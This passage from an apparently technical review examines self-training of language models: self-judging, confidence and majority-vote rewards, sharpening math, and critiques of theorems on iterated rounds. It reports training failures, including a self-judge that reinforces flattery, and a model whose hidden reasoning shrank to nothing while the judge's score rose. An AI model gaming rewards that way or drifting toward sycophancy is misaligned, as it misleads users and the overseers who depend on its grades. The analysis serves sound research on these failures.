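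Both methods can remove random errors, which rarely repeat, but neither can detect an error that the model makes every time. The current model and the previous round's model were trained from the same starting model. If both wrongly rate confident answers as expert, their rankings will agree, and the method that compares them will treat the label as reliable.

### Longer reasoning before the grade

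People usually judge better if they think first, and models can be trained to do the same. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method, called Self-Taught Evaluators. It takes prompts that people wrote, produces a good answer and a deliberately worse one for each, and has the model reason about which is better. Training keeps only the reasoning that picks the better answer. Because that answer is known in advance, the method doesn't need human labels, but it can only teach the model to notice flaws that someone knows how to produce on purpose.

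Making the judge write more does not reliably help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions and varied how the judge gave its verdicts. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the judge decided whether the answer met them. The judges were separate models, so the study does not test self-judging directly, but one was a weak model with 3 billion parameters.

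In the standard order, the judge writes a critique and then a verdict. Putting the verdict first trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was clearest with the weak judge. Averaged over four tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the weak judge scored 27.0 in the standard order and 29.7 with the verdict first. Replacing the weak judge with a 20-billion-parameter one, in the standard order, gave only 28.9. The paper's tentative explanation is that a weak judge writes inaccurate critiques and then bases its verdict on them.

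A more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, scores from 0 to 10 usually worked better than true-or-false verdicts, even though the scores matched the majority judgment of three stronger models less often. The scores produced fewer ties, which matters because many reinforcement-learning methods, including the one in this study, reward an answer only for doing better than other answers to the same prompt. If the judge gives all of those answers the same grade, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

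### Saturated grades

Model judges can give nearly every answer the same grade. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plans that a second, frozen model turned into code. They wanted to reward good reasoning as well as working code, so they tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge of the plans. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged plans (95.5%).

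The trained model scored 51.5% on coding tests with this judge, 52.3% with a reward based only on running the code, and 54.9% when a trained reward model replaced the judge. That reward model had learned from sound reasoning alongside versions with deliberate errors, so it was trained to tell similar plans apart. The judge was a separate model from the same family as the model in training and about the same size, so a self-judge of that size would probably have given equally generous scores.

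Saturation tends to get worse as self-training succeeds, because a better model writes fewer answers that deserve a low grade. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by taking the rejected answer in each pair from an older version of the model. This restores the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, and it brought large gains over ordinary self-rewarding. But the labels then depend partly on the assumption that the older model's answers are worse, and less on the judge's grades.

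### A self-judge against a stronger judge

*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) compared a self-judge directly with a stronger judge. The study used a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2,302 school maths problems that the model had solved correctly in every sampled attempt. Because all the solutions were correct, an answer key could not separate them, and the judge had to decide which was better reasoned. The task resembles open-ended grading in this respect, but the researchers could still measure whether training had raised accuracy on a separate test.

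They trained on the rankings with DPO and with a second method that has no explicit penalty for drifting from the reference model. The table shows the change in accuracy from the initial 67.8%.

| Source of the ranking | DPO | Method without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, a stronger model | +7.7 points | +2.5 points |
| The model itself | +1.5 points | −12.4 points |
| Random | −0.1 points | −3.3 points |

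With DPO, the model's own rankings produced about a fifth of the gain that the stronger judge's rankings did, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. With the other method, the model's own rankings did much more damage than random rankings. They correlated slightly negatively with the stronger judge's (−0.2), so the model tended to reward different things rather than the same things with more noise. DPO probably limited the damage by keeping the trained model close to the starting model.

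The result does not hold for every task. On long sums, the two judges' rankings correlated weakly but positively, and the method without the drift penalty raised accuracy from 10.6% to 18.8% with the self-judge and to 19.7% with the stronger one. The result also comes from a very small base model with no instruction training. A current frontier model would surely be better at grading school maths, but its developers would want it to judge much harder things, and Hiss and colleagues have no data on that.

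### Written principles

Judging is easier when the developer writes down what counts as a good answer. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI. A model answered provocative prompts, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a short written principle, and the researchers fine-tuned on the rewritten versions. A model then used such principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the choices. People still supplied the preferences about helpfulness. As Yuan and colleagues point out, the reward model was separate and stayed fixed, so the judge did not change along with the policy.

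In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it says it uses in training. The constitution replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Claude uses the constitution to write and rank answers for training later versions of itself.

People choose the standard in both cases, but the model has to apply it. Even a simple principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" only works if the model can tell which answer is less harmful. Explanations may generalise better than rules, but they require more understanding, because the model has to extend the reasons to situations their writers never considered.

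Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, and training on documents about the constitution also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. These findings suggest that a starting model can apply a principle more widely than its training examples cover, although the experiments concern what a model learns from explanations and do not measure how well it grades itself.

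The most specific version of this approach gives each question its own marking criteria. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used medical and scientific datasets that supply these criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, judged whether each answer met each criterion, and the method used the judge's internal computations to work out which words had earned the reward. The average score over four tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6. With a 30-billion-parameter judge it reached 45.3, so the self-judge achieved about 94% of the larger judge's gain.

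This is the best result for a weak self-judge on open-ended questions among these studies, and it contrasts sharply with the maths experiment. The criteria probably helped by reducing judgment to simpler checks. A model can tell whether an answer advises the patient to see a doctor just by understanding the sentence, but it needs some medical knowledge to tell whether the advice is good. The final tests used the same kind of criteria as the training, so they could not reveal faults that the criteria left out. A person or a stronger model also has to write a new list for each question, which loses much of the saving that made self-judging attractive.

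### Errors that the policy and the judge share

Model judges often favour their own answers and those of similar models, a bias called self-preference or self-enhancement. This bias distorts comparisons between models, but its effect on self-training is less obvious because every candidate answer comes from the same model. If the judge added one point to every answer, the ranking would stay the same unless some grades reached the top of the scale and became ties.

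The harm comes from a bonus that varies from answer to answer. A judge may raise scores most for the answers that are most typical of the model. If so, the grade partly measures familiarity, and training on it pushes the model further toward its typical answers. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers when their own solutions resemble the generator's, which gives some support to this idea.

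Values are a harder case than maths because the model may have the wrong standard, rather than failing to apply the right one. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers and is candid in the other 40%, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The table shows the results of the usual update with β = 1, the latest model as the reference and fixed grades. A judge that prefers one kind of answer gives it one extra point.

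| Share of flattering answers | Judge prefers candour | Judge is indifferent | Judge prefers flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After round 1 | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| After round 2 | 17% | 60% | 92% |

In the first column, the model's answers have a recurring flaw, but the model marks it down when it grades them. Self-training works well here, and advocates of the method have this situation in mind. In the last column, the policy and the judge share the flaw, and the loop strengthens it while the average grade goes up. More samples, a consistency check or a meta-judge with the same values would not help, because nothing inside the loop marks flattery as a mistake.

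The middle column is too optimistic about real training. Training on the qualities a judge rewards can also change qualities it does not score. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages against a separate judge of helpfulness. Where the task called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source text instead. The judge also never saw the model's hidden reasoning. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved.

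The developers could catch these failures because a simple program can count characters and recognise a script, but no such program exists for candour or fairness. A developer who suspects a shared error in judging these qualities needs another source of judgement, such as people or a model with different faults, and must still decide which to trust when the judgements disagree. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic accepts that training may have gone wrong in this way. It asks Claude to put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other aims, including its own ethical judgement, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

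## How the update sharpens the starting model's preferences

The information limit rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that a result computed from a source alone cannot carry more information about the world than the source does. In self-training, the source is the starting model, and the result is everything the loop derives from it, including the answers, the grades and the final model. Random choices during sampling add no information about the world, because they don't depend on what is true.

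Huang and colleagues reply that the inequality measures information but not the computation needed to extract it. The number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so the factors add no information in the technical sense, but finding them still takes work. On this view, a model has "hidden knowledge" that its ordinary answers don't show, and self-training reduces the computation needed to reach it. The trained model gives at once an answer that the starting model could find only by sampling and comparing many candidates. The inequality still limits what the final model can know, but a model may start well below that limit. In the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, the models that recognised facts they could not recall had hidden knowledge of this kind.

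### Scoring an answer and finding the likeliest one

Huang and colleagues look for hidden knowledge in the model's most probable answer. The model can score a given answer in one pass over the text, but finding the most probable answer is much harder because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token answers.

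Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can fail to find the most likely full answer. Suppose an answer starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, the model has ten equally likely endings, so each full answer starting with A has a probability of 6%. After B, one ending has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, so the full answers have probabilities of 36% and 4%. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a 6% answer instead of the 36% one.

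Huang and colleagues prove that finding the most likely answer is NP-hard, even for a simple class of models that can sample and score answers quickly. The proof builds a model whose most likely answer solves the max-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. No known method solves this problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The result covers the worst case, so finding the most likely answer may be far easier for real language models.

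Greedy decoding finds the most likely answer if that answer has a probability above 50%. Each of its tokens must then also have a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding always picks that token. Training therefore only has to raise the most likely answer's probability above 50% for greedy decoding to find it.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

The simplest self-reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives it. With this reward, the exact solution of the penalised training problem becomes

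$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Training raises the probability of every answer to the same power, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Huang and colleagues call the general process sharpening: moving probability towards the answers that the model already scores highest. At β = 1 the exponent is 2, so an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. The order of the answers cannot change, because raising two probabilities to the same power keeps the larger one larger.

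The table applies the formula to the three explanations of why the sky is blue.

| Answer | Starting model | β = 1 (exponent 2) | β = 1/3 (exponent 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky reflects the sea | 60% | 70.3% | 84.9% |
| Air scatters sunlight | 39% | 29.7% | 15.1% |
| Air scatters blue light far more than red | 1% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |

The best explanation almost disappeared, but when the reward was the model's grade from 0 to 5, one round raised it from 1% to 11%. Grades and probabilities are both self-rewards covered by the broad definition of sharpening, but they can rank answers differently, as they did in the self-rewarding run that Zhou, Guo and colleagues examined. The claim that self-training only amplifies a model's existing ranking is therefore a theorem about confidence rewards, and it doesn't automatically apply to a model that judges its own answers with a grading prompt.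 He and colleagues, who argue for the claim most strongly, leave general self-rewarding methods out of their analysis.

Sharpening improves the answers only if the likelier ones tend to be better. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, turn this into an equation. With α for the exponent, π_α for the sharpened policy and u for true quality, average quality on a prompt changes at the rate

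$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(u,\ \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The generation-verification gap also depended on a covariance between quality and the judge's weights. Here, the model's confidence replaces those weights. The covariance is computed under the sharpened policy, so its sign can change as sharpening continues. Suppose a model gives one wrong text a probability of 30%, gives two wordings of the right answer 25% each, and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over twenty other wrong texts.

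| Exponent | 1 (starting model) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a right answer | 50% | 58% | 49% | 32% |

Mild sharpening helps by removing the twenty unlikely errors, but the single most likely text is wrong, so strong sharpening hurts. With a large enough exponent, the model would write only that text.

Sharpening whole answers also differs from sharpening each token, as a language model's "temperature" setting does. In the example with A and B, squaring the probabilities of the first token makes the model start with A 69% of the time, while squaring the probabilities of whole answers makes it start with B 78% of the time. Tomihari and Sato prove that the difference depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over continuations. Whole-answer sharpening favours tokens after which the model puts most of its probability on a few continuations.

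They tested both kinds on 500 competition maths problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an exponent of 4. To sharpen whole answers without training, they used an existing procedure that repeatedly proposes a change to an answer and accepts or rejects it based partly on how probable the result is. They then generated answers to 500 other problems with this slow procedure and fine-tuned the model on those answers, without using an answer key.

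| Model and sampling method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary sampling | 50.8% |
| Starting model, each token sharpened | 68.3% |
| Starting model, whole answers sharpened | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, ordinary sampling | 64.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, each token sharpened | 72.2% |

The jump from 50.8% to 72.2% overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because changing the temperature, which needs no training, accounts for most of it. Fine-tuning gains about four points over that baseline. In the same experiment, whole-answer sharpening also raised the confidence of a network with random weights, but that network got every problem wrong before and after. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that the models had seen the test problems in pretraining. If the models had seen them, confidence would track correctness more closely on these problems than on new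 ones.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A majority-vote reward pays 1 for an answer that matches the most common final answer among the model's samples and 0 for any other. He and colleagues put this reward into the same solution. The update multiplies the probability of each text that reaches the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and every other text by 1, and then rescales. If p is the total probability of the majority answer before the update, its new probability is

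$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows three rounds at β = 1 for a prompt on which the second most likely answer starts nearly as likely as the majority answer. Each round uses the previous round's model as the reference.

| | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
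| Majority answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Runner-up | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so the reward rises by the same amount either way. Accuracy on this prompt rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is correct, but falls from 35% to 4% if the runner-up is correct.

Majority voting and confidence can also push the same starting model in opposite directions. In the example with two wordings of the right answer, the most likely text was wrong, so strong sharpening on log-probability favoured the error. A majority vote adds up the probabilities of all texts that reach the same final answer. This gives the right answer 50%, against 30% for its strongest rival, so training strengthens the right answer. The reward that the researcher picks therefore partly determines what counts as the model's "preference".

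Real training takes one gradient step per round and so moves only part of the way to the optimum. He and colleagues prove that such training converges if the majority answer stays the same in every round and each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The probability of the initial majority answer then approaches 1, and the probability left for everything else shrinks geometrically. In the limit the model writes only texts that reach that answer, in the same proportions as the starting model did. The theorem gives a shrinkage factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round, but the proof supports this rate only if every update reaches its optimum, and smaller steps converge more slowly.

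The assumption of a stable majority is reasonable when the vote uses many samples. He et al. tested it on four maths problems with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to about 99% over 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs used only eight samples. If one answer has a probability of 40% and another 35%, the second gets more votes than the first in about 36% of eight-sample draws. When the starting model gives its top answers similar probabilities, chance in the early rounds can therefore determine which one wins.

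The formula also treats each prompt separately, although one network answers them all. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could win every majority vote by answering "0" to all maths problems. The penalty for drifting would normally discourage this, but the default training runs of He and colleagues had no such penalty. In one extreme test, they computed the majority-vote rewards once and then made 1,024 small updates with those fixed rewards. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero. They take this to confirm that training can reach the optimum in the formula. But the formula strengthens right majorities as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't by itself explain a score of zero, and the updates probably damaged the model in other ways.

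He and colleagues extend the argument to other self-rewards based on confidence and agreement, but they give only a proof sketch for most of them. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, which rewards next-token probabilities that are far from uniform. They say this reward needs a separate analysis.

### How many samples sharpening needs

The formulas describe the best possible result of an update, but a trainer has to find the answers worth reinforcing by sampling. Huang and colleagues study a trainer who can draw prompts, sample answers from the starting model and look up the probability of each sampled answer. The goal is a model that usually gives the starting model's likeliest answer, on nearly all prompts. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient

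$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where π₀ is the starting model and y*(x) is its likeliest answer to the prompt x. The inverse of a probability is the average number of samples it takes to see the answer once. An answer with a probability of 0.02 takes 50 samples on average. Four samples, the number in the first self-rewarding experiments, include it about 8% of the time, 50 samples include it 64% of the time, and 150 samples include it 95% of the time. Recognising the answer is then trivial, because it has a higher probability than anything else in the batch.

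The coefficient C depends mostly on the hard prompts. If the likeliest answer has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.02 on the other half, C is 26, even though the average probability is 0.26.

Huang and colleagues prove that for some families of models, any method needs a total number of samples of at least the order of

$$\frac{C \,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^{2}\,\big(1+\log(C/\epsilon)\big)}$$

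where |Π| is the number of models in the family and ε is the share of prompts on which the trainer tolerates failure. The required number grows almost in proportion to C. The proof constructs a case in which most prompts have an obvious answer and teach the trainer nothing. On the few other prompts, a large number of answers are almost equally likely, except for one that is about twice as likely as each of the rest. Until the trainer happens to draw that answer, the other samples give hardly any clue to which it is. Fu and colleagues use a similar construction in their analysis of repeated rounds. The bound is about the worst family of models, so a particular language model may need far fewer samples.

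A simple method nearly matches the bound. The trainer samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes the model on the results. This requires on the order of C/ε samples per prompt, which means hundreds if C = 50 and failure is allowed on 10% of prompts. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the distribution of the selected answers, but Huang and colleagues give an example in which the original architecture cannot represent a sharpened model.

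Trainers can use fewer samples on easy prompts by deciding when to stop as they sample. Suppose the trained model should give the most likely answer at least 90% of the time. The stopping rule that Huang and colleagues propose needs 6 samples if the most likely answer drawn so far has a probability of 0.5, but 150 if that probability is 0.02. This rule reduces the number of samples needed when ε is small, but that number still grows with C.

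The theory is hard to apply literally to long answers. If a model writes 200 tokens and gives each a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability below one in a billion, and no trainer could expect to sample it twice. Huang and colleagues therefore extend their results to answers that are nearly as likely as the most likely one, which weakens the coverage requirement. They also report that 50 samples almost always included a correct answer on every task they tested, and suggest that coverage may be good in practice. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the coefficient depends on the probability of the most likely text, not on whether the final answer is correct. Several of the tasks were also yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, on which 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right option.

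Deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on coverage. If the score of every answer is a weighted sum of ten known features, about ten well-chosen answers are enough to work out the weights. The weights then determine the score of every other answer, including ones the starting model would almost never write. Huang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus. For simple models with this structure, the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the number of features, while filtering and fine-tuning can need exponentially many.

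The result requires the most likely answer to lead the next by a clear margin. The trainer must also be able to look up the probability of any text, not just sampled text, and the family of models must have a structure that makes one answer informative about others. Nobody has shown that large language models have enough of this structure for the result to apply.

Exploration may also do little to reduce the computation that self-training needs. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the related problem of training a simple model against an outside reward. They found that exploration can make the number of reward queries independent of coverage. However, the number of samples an algorithm must draw from the model still grows with a similar coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on the drift penalty.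 Saving queries is valuable when human experts provide the reward. A confidence reward takes only about as much computation as reading the answer once, so the main expense in self-training is computation rather than reward queries. If this result carries over to self-rewards, poor coverage makes self-training slow even with good exploration.

### Whether likelier answers are better

Huang and colleagues tested whether the answers that a model scores highest are any good, using seven models and six sets of questions on maths, logic and science. For each question, they sampled up to 50 answers and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat a random sample for every combination of model and task.

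Greedy decoding was harder to beat. Every model beat it on at least one task, and every task had at least one model that beat it, but some combinations of model and task did worse than greedy decoding. The researchers examined four combinations more closely and found that correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, though the difference was less clear on the logic questions.

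Selecting for probability failed in two ways. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, were so weak on a task that their confidence carried little information. In other cases, the most probable answers were just the shortest, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on school maths because the short answers left out reasoning it needed. Dividing the log-probability by the length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

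Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each of two models on its own most likely answers. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with greedy decoding from the starting model.

| Model | Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Competition maths | +19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Logic questions | +12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | School maths | +1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Competition maths | +8.9% |

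These figures are probably near the best the method can do, because the researchers chose combinations that had already done well without training and reported the best version of the model from each run. The Mistral result also varied a lot between repeats.

A model's probabilities contain information about correctness that the total probability of the finished text leaves out. Zhang and colleagues split each line of reasoning into steps and, after each step, measured the probability the model gave each final answer its samples had reached. The model usually favoured the eventual answer early and consistently in correct solutions, but switched between answers for longer in incorrect ones. They built a self-reward from this pattern, with a bonus for variety, and used it to train Llama-3.2-3B. The trained model scored 51.2% on competition maths, compared with 51.8% for a model trained with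 the answer key. So the choice of self-reward affects how much of the starting model's knowledge the training can use, much as the choice of grading prompt did for self-judges.

### Training on one problem at a time

Benchmark averages do not show whether training corrects errors or only makes the model more consistent. To find out, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems, for 100 passes with eight samples per pass. The reward was the average log-probability per token. After each pass, they checked whether the model's greedy answer was right.

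In 22 of the 25 runs, training only made the model more confident in the answer it initially preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two of the other three runs changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the third changed a right answer to a wrong one.

The three reversals don't contradict the proof that sharpening preserves the order of answers, because greedy decoding does not always find the answer that the model scores highest. In both runs that corrected an error, the sample with the highest reward was usually right from early on, even while the greedy answer was still wrong. Training brought the greedy answer into line with a preference the model already had, a small example of hidden knowledge becoming easier to reach. In the run that went from right to wrong, the highest-scoring sample kept alternating between right and wrong answers.

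The second reason is that averaging the log-probability over tokens changes the formula. A 10-token answer with a log-probability of −5 is likelier than a 100-token answer with a log-probability of −10, but its average per token is lower, at −0.5 compared with −0.1. The reward therefore favours the longer answer, and if the drift penalty is weak enough, training can make that answer the likelier of the two.

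Only two of these 25 runs ended with a correction, which is fairly good evidence that, for individual problems, training amplifies preferences and does not correct errors. But the sample is small and comes from a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. The count also covers only the problem each run trained on, and training on one problem can change the answers to others.

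## Whether repetition removes the dependence on the starting model

A single round of sharpening needs many samples when the starting model rarely produces its own most likely answer. Repetition might solve this problem, because a first round that makes the model slightly more confident gives the second round a better starting model. Fu and colleagues build a theory on this idea and conclude that iteration "robustly overcomes poor initialization". Read in the everyday sense, this would mean that the starting model doesn't matter after enough rounds.

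### The case for independence

The theory uses the confidence reward. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each of n prompts and uses its own log-probabilities as the rewards. A DPO-style update then produces the next model, which supplies the reward and the reference for the next round. The confidence reward is far simpler than a written grade, but Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which it beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

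Each round's model has a condition number κ, which is the coverage coefficient computed for that model. A model that puts all its probability on a single answer to each prompt has κ = 1, and κ is larger for models whose probability is more spread out.

Their first theorem concerns a single round. Call the round a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its top answer a probability of at most one half, the level above which greedy decoding is sure to find it. For some families of models, whatever the algorithm, the share of prompts that end in failure is at least of the order

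$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where κ₀ belongs to the starting model and |Π| is the number of models in the family. Halving this failure rate takes four times as many examples. If κ₀ log|Π| is about as large as n, one round cannot work reliably.

The second theorem covers T rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order

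$$\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{s^{\,T-1}}}\,\right]\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s = 1+\sqrt{nc}$$

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the process gives to its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. The first term in the brackets is a floor that doesn't change with the number of rounds. The second term, which contains κ₀, decays exponentially, and with n = 10,000 and c = 0.02, each extra round divides it by about 3.9.

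Fu and colleagues interpret this as a two-stage process. In the early rounds, the model rewards its own confident answers and becomes more consistent, which lowers κ. Once κ is small, the model's error shrinks at the ordinary statistical rate of 1/√n. They calculate that the number of rounds needed to make the starting term negligible grows only with the logarithm of κ₀, so even a very diffuse starting model should need few rounds.

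They also note that experiments on self-rewarding show large early gains followed by a plateau, as exponential decay would predict. This is weak support, because the two self-judged rounds in Yuan and colleagues' experiment raised the win rate by 5.5 and 5.0 points, with little sign of a plateau. The reward there was also a written grade, which the theory does not cover.

### Three exact rounds

The simplest way to test the claim is to work out what the updates do without sampling error. The meaning of β varies, because Fu and colleagues divide the drift penalty by β when they state the objective but multiply it by β in their training loss and proof, as Huang and colleagues do throughout. When the penalty is multiplied by β, the exponent of an exact update is 1 + 1/β.

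At β = 1, each round squares the model's answer probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Because the reward comes from the latest model, three rounds raise the starting probabilities to the eighth power before rescaling. If the starting model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time, then after three rounds the model gives the first wrong answer about 88% of the time and the right answer about 12% of the time.

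| | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite (wrong) | 45% | 55.5% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| Right answer | 35% | 33.6% | 26.0% | 11.8% |
| Other wrong answer | 20% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| κ on this prompt | 2.22 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.14 |

The condition number improves in every round, as the two-stage reading predicts, but accuracy falls from 35% to 12%. The starting model's first choice remains, and more rounds would only entrench it. Here a flawed starting model amplifies its own biases, which Fu and colleagues say their result safeguards against.

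With exact updates, one stronger round can also achieve anything that repetition does. A single round at β = 1/7 has the same exponent of 8. The T-round theorem requires β to be at most about 1/√n, which gives an exponent of around 100 for n = 10,000 examples. One exact round at that setting would leave the right answer with less than a billionth of the probability.

Repetition can even increase the dependence on the starting model. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and two nearly identical models give the right answer 51% and 49% of the time. After six rounds of squaring and renormalizing each model's answer probabilities, the first model gives the right answer 93% of the time and the second 7%.

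Majority-vote rewards behave in the same way. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses a question with one right and one wrong answer, where p is the probability of the right one and an odd number of samples vote on the label. With three samples, its equation for the training dynamics works out as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \sqrt{2}\,\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

where η is the learning rate. The last factor decides the direction: p rises towards 1 from anywhere above one half and falls towards 0 from anywhere below it. A model at exactly one half stays there in theory, but the slightest push sends it to one side or the other. He and colleagues reach the same destination in their convergence theorem, where the starting majority takes all the probability.

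Sampling error can break the dependence on the starting model, since an unlucky vote can replace the favourite answer with another. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies vision-language models that adapt while in use, bounds how often this happens. With exact updates, the favourite stays on top unless another answer ties with it or gets more votes in some round. If the probability that the favourite fails to win a strict majority of the first vote is at most b, it stays on top through all T rounds with probability at least (1 − b)ᵀ. At b = 1%, it survives ten rounds at least 90% of the time. Sampling error sometimes replaces a wrong favourite with a right one, but it isn't directed towards correct answers and can also displace a right favourite.

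### What counts as success

The T-round theorem permits all of this because its definition of success doesn't depend on whether answers are correct. A model succeeds on a prompt when it gives almost all its probability to its own most likely answer, so a model that replies "0" to everything with complete certainty succeeds on every prompt. What Fu and colleagues call performance is therefore the model's confidence throughout. They partly concede this when they write that the early rounds do not aim to fit any true external preference, but their second stage doesn't use an external preference either.

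The one-round theorem, as stated, uses the same definition of failure, so it could not hold for every algorithm. An algorithm could ignore its data, return the model that always replies "0", and never fail. The proof avoids this by using a stricter target, which requires the new model to put most of its probability on the starting model's most likely reply. The proof adapts a lower bound from Huang and colleagues, who state that target explicitly.

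The theorem that makes one round look hopeless and the theorem that makes many rounds look safe have different targets. Under the stricter target, repetition does not overcome the barrier, because the procedure samples from the starting model only in the first round. Later rounds sample from models built from those first n examples, and the lower bound applies to anything an algorithm can compute from the examples, including a hundred further rounds. If n examples were too few to reveal the responses the starting model rates most likely, later rounds can make the model confident only in what it learned in the first round.

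When the first round has enough examples, top answers carry over from one model to the next. Each step of the T-round proof bounds how often the new model fails to concentrate on the previous model's top answer. If the new model gives that answer more than half its probability, it is also the new model's top answer.

### The constant that brings the starting model back

Because of how the theorem's bound defines c, it does not even show that a diffuse starting model and a decisive one end up equally confident.

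In the version dated February 2026, c is still a minimum over all prompts and all rounds, including round 0. The starting model therefore gives its top answer a probability of at least c on every prompt. This means that κ₀, the average of the inverse probabilities, is at most 1/c, and √κ₀ is at most 1/√c. The decaying term starts no higher than the floor and only gets smaller, so removing it completely can at best halve the bound.

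The model from the earlier example has a coverage coefficient κ₀ of 26, and its top answer has a probability of only 0.02 on half the prompts. For this model, c is at most 0.02. The table uses c = 0.02 and n = 10,000.

| Rounds | Floor term | Decaying term | Sum in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 5.10 | 12.17 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 1.31 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 7.07 | 0.34 | 7.41 |
| No limit | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 |

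Both parts of the bound depend on the starting model. The supposedly independent part is the larger of the two, and it is also more sensitive to the starting model, because c is set by the single worst prompt while κ₀ averages over prompts. Under exact updates, the top answer's probability never falls, so its minimum occurs in round 0 and c equals the starting model's lowest confidence. Exact updates also widen the top answer's lead in every round, so γ, the smallest lead, is the starting model's own.

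More data improves the bound. Ignoring logarithms, one round with four times as many examples would halve the bound through the factor 1/√n, making it at least as good as the bound for endless rounds at the original size.

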